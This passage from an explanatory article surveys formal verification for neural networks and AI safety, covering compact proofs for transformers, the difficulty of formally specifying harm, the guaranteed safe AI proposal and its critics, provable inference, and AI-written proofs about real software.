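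Jason Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 such networks. Each strategy proved a minimum accuracy over all inputs, which is a broader guarantee than robustness around one example. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the network, and more accurate explanations gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was small errors in the weights that followed no pattern. An explanation doesn't account for these errors, so the proof has to assume that they all add up in the worst way.

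This may be a serious problem for larger models, which have many more layers in which errors can accumulate. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) therefore restricts the claim to be proved. Its method extracts a circuit, the part of a transformer that carries out one task, and considers only a finite set of inputs and a few candidate answers. A solver can then check, for example, whether a connection in the circuit is necessary. Such a proof can show that an explanation is right about one task, but not what the model does on other tasks.

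### What should the proof be about?

Even with faster verifiers, researchers would still have to decide what to prove. Robustness has an exact definition, but "gives no harmful advice" has no agreed formal statement. Whether an answer is harmful can depend on facts that never appear in the conversation. For example, advice to take ibuprofen is fine for most adults but can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease.

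One response is to train a classifier to judge harm and define "harmful" as whatever it flags. This makes the property exact, but a proof would only show that the two networks agree, much as a proof on the cGAN benchmark shows that a generator and a distance estimator agree. Probabilistic methods have the same difficulty. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates limits on how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt, but someone still has to decide which answers count as harmful.

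Some rules for language models can be stated exactly, such as never sending a message that contains a credit card number. But an ordinary program can enforce that rule by checking each outgoing message, without any proof about the network. Formal verification would add the most where no such filter exists, and those cases are often the hardest to specify.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

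In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others proposed a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Advocates argue that testing is not enough for systems whose rare failures could be catastrophic. The verifier could check each plan the system proposes before anyone carries it out, instead of analysing every neuron.

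Andrew Dickson argued the same year that such proposals cannot provide strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof covers a model of the world, and Dickson doubts that anyone can model the most worrying threats precisely enough or measure the starting conditions the proof would need. He does not deny that formal proofs work for software.

One of the competition's benchmarks, LSNC-ReLU, illustrates the gap between model and world. It requires proofs that a drone controller is stable, but Ladner and colleagues explain that it uses a small neural network, trained to approximate the drone's motion, in place of the laws of physics. The proofs therefore cover only that approximation. Engineers could measure how far a real drone departs from it and allow for the difference, because a drone's motion is well understood. There is no comparable model of how a person will react to advice, so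 Dickson's objection is much stronger for a general assistant than for a controller.

A safety proof is also useless to someone who cannot tell whether the proven network is the one they are using. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that could let users check this. A provider commits to a particular model and then proves that this model produced each response, so a routing service could not secretly substitute a cheaper one. The proof shows which model produced an answer, but not whether the answer is helpful or harmful.

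Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, proposes a way to avoid verifying powerful networks in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. He would use the networks to discover algorithms, then have AI turn what they have learned into ordinary programs with proofs. He compares this to asking Bengio, if he found a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, to write a program that could be verified instead of flying the rocket himself. Under the proposal, a person writes the specification, an AI system writes the program and the proof, and a small checker confirms that the proof shows the program meets the specification. Tegmark says such a checker would be 300 lines of Python.

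The talk reports that AI's success rate at proving programs written by people correct rose from 68% to 96% in a year. It also reports that when AI had to write both the program and the proof, it succeeded on 82% of problems in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, three languages used for verified software.

More recent work has moved from test problems to widely used software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Jason Gross, who worked on the compact proofs for transformers, is a co-author. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the code finishes without crashing, misusing memory or failing one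 of its built-in checks. They cover 239 entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, and rely on a mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

This is strong evidence that AI can produce proofs about real programs, which is half of Tegmark's proposal. The other half is getting a network's knowledge into a program. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent systems can extract a larger share of their own knowledge, but offers no experiment that tests this. Flight control is a promising case because the ACAS Xu networks were meant to replace a lookup table, so engineers already had an explicit version of what the networks were supposed to do.

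Nobody has such a version for recognising a cat or advising a patient. A program extracted from a network might be easier to inspect, but a person would still have to write the specification it must meet. Not crashing is unusually easy to specify because it means the same thing for every program, but a program that never crashes could still give every patient the same wrong dose.
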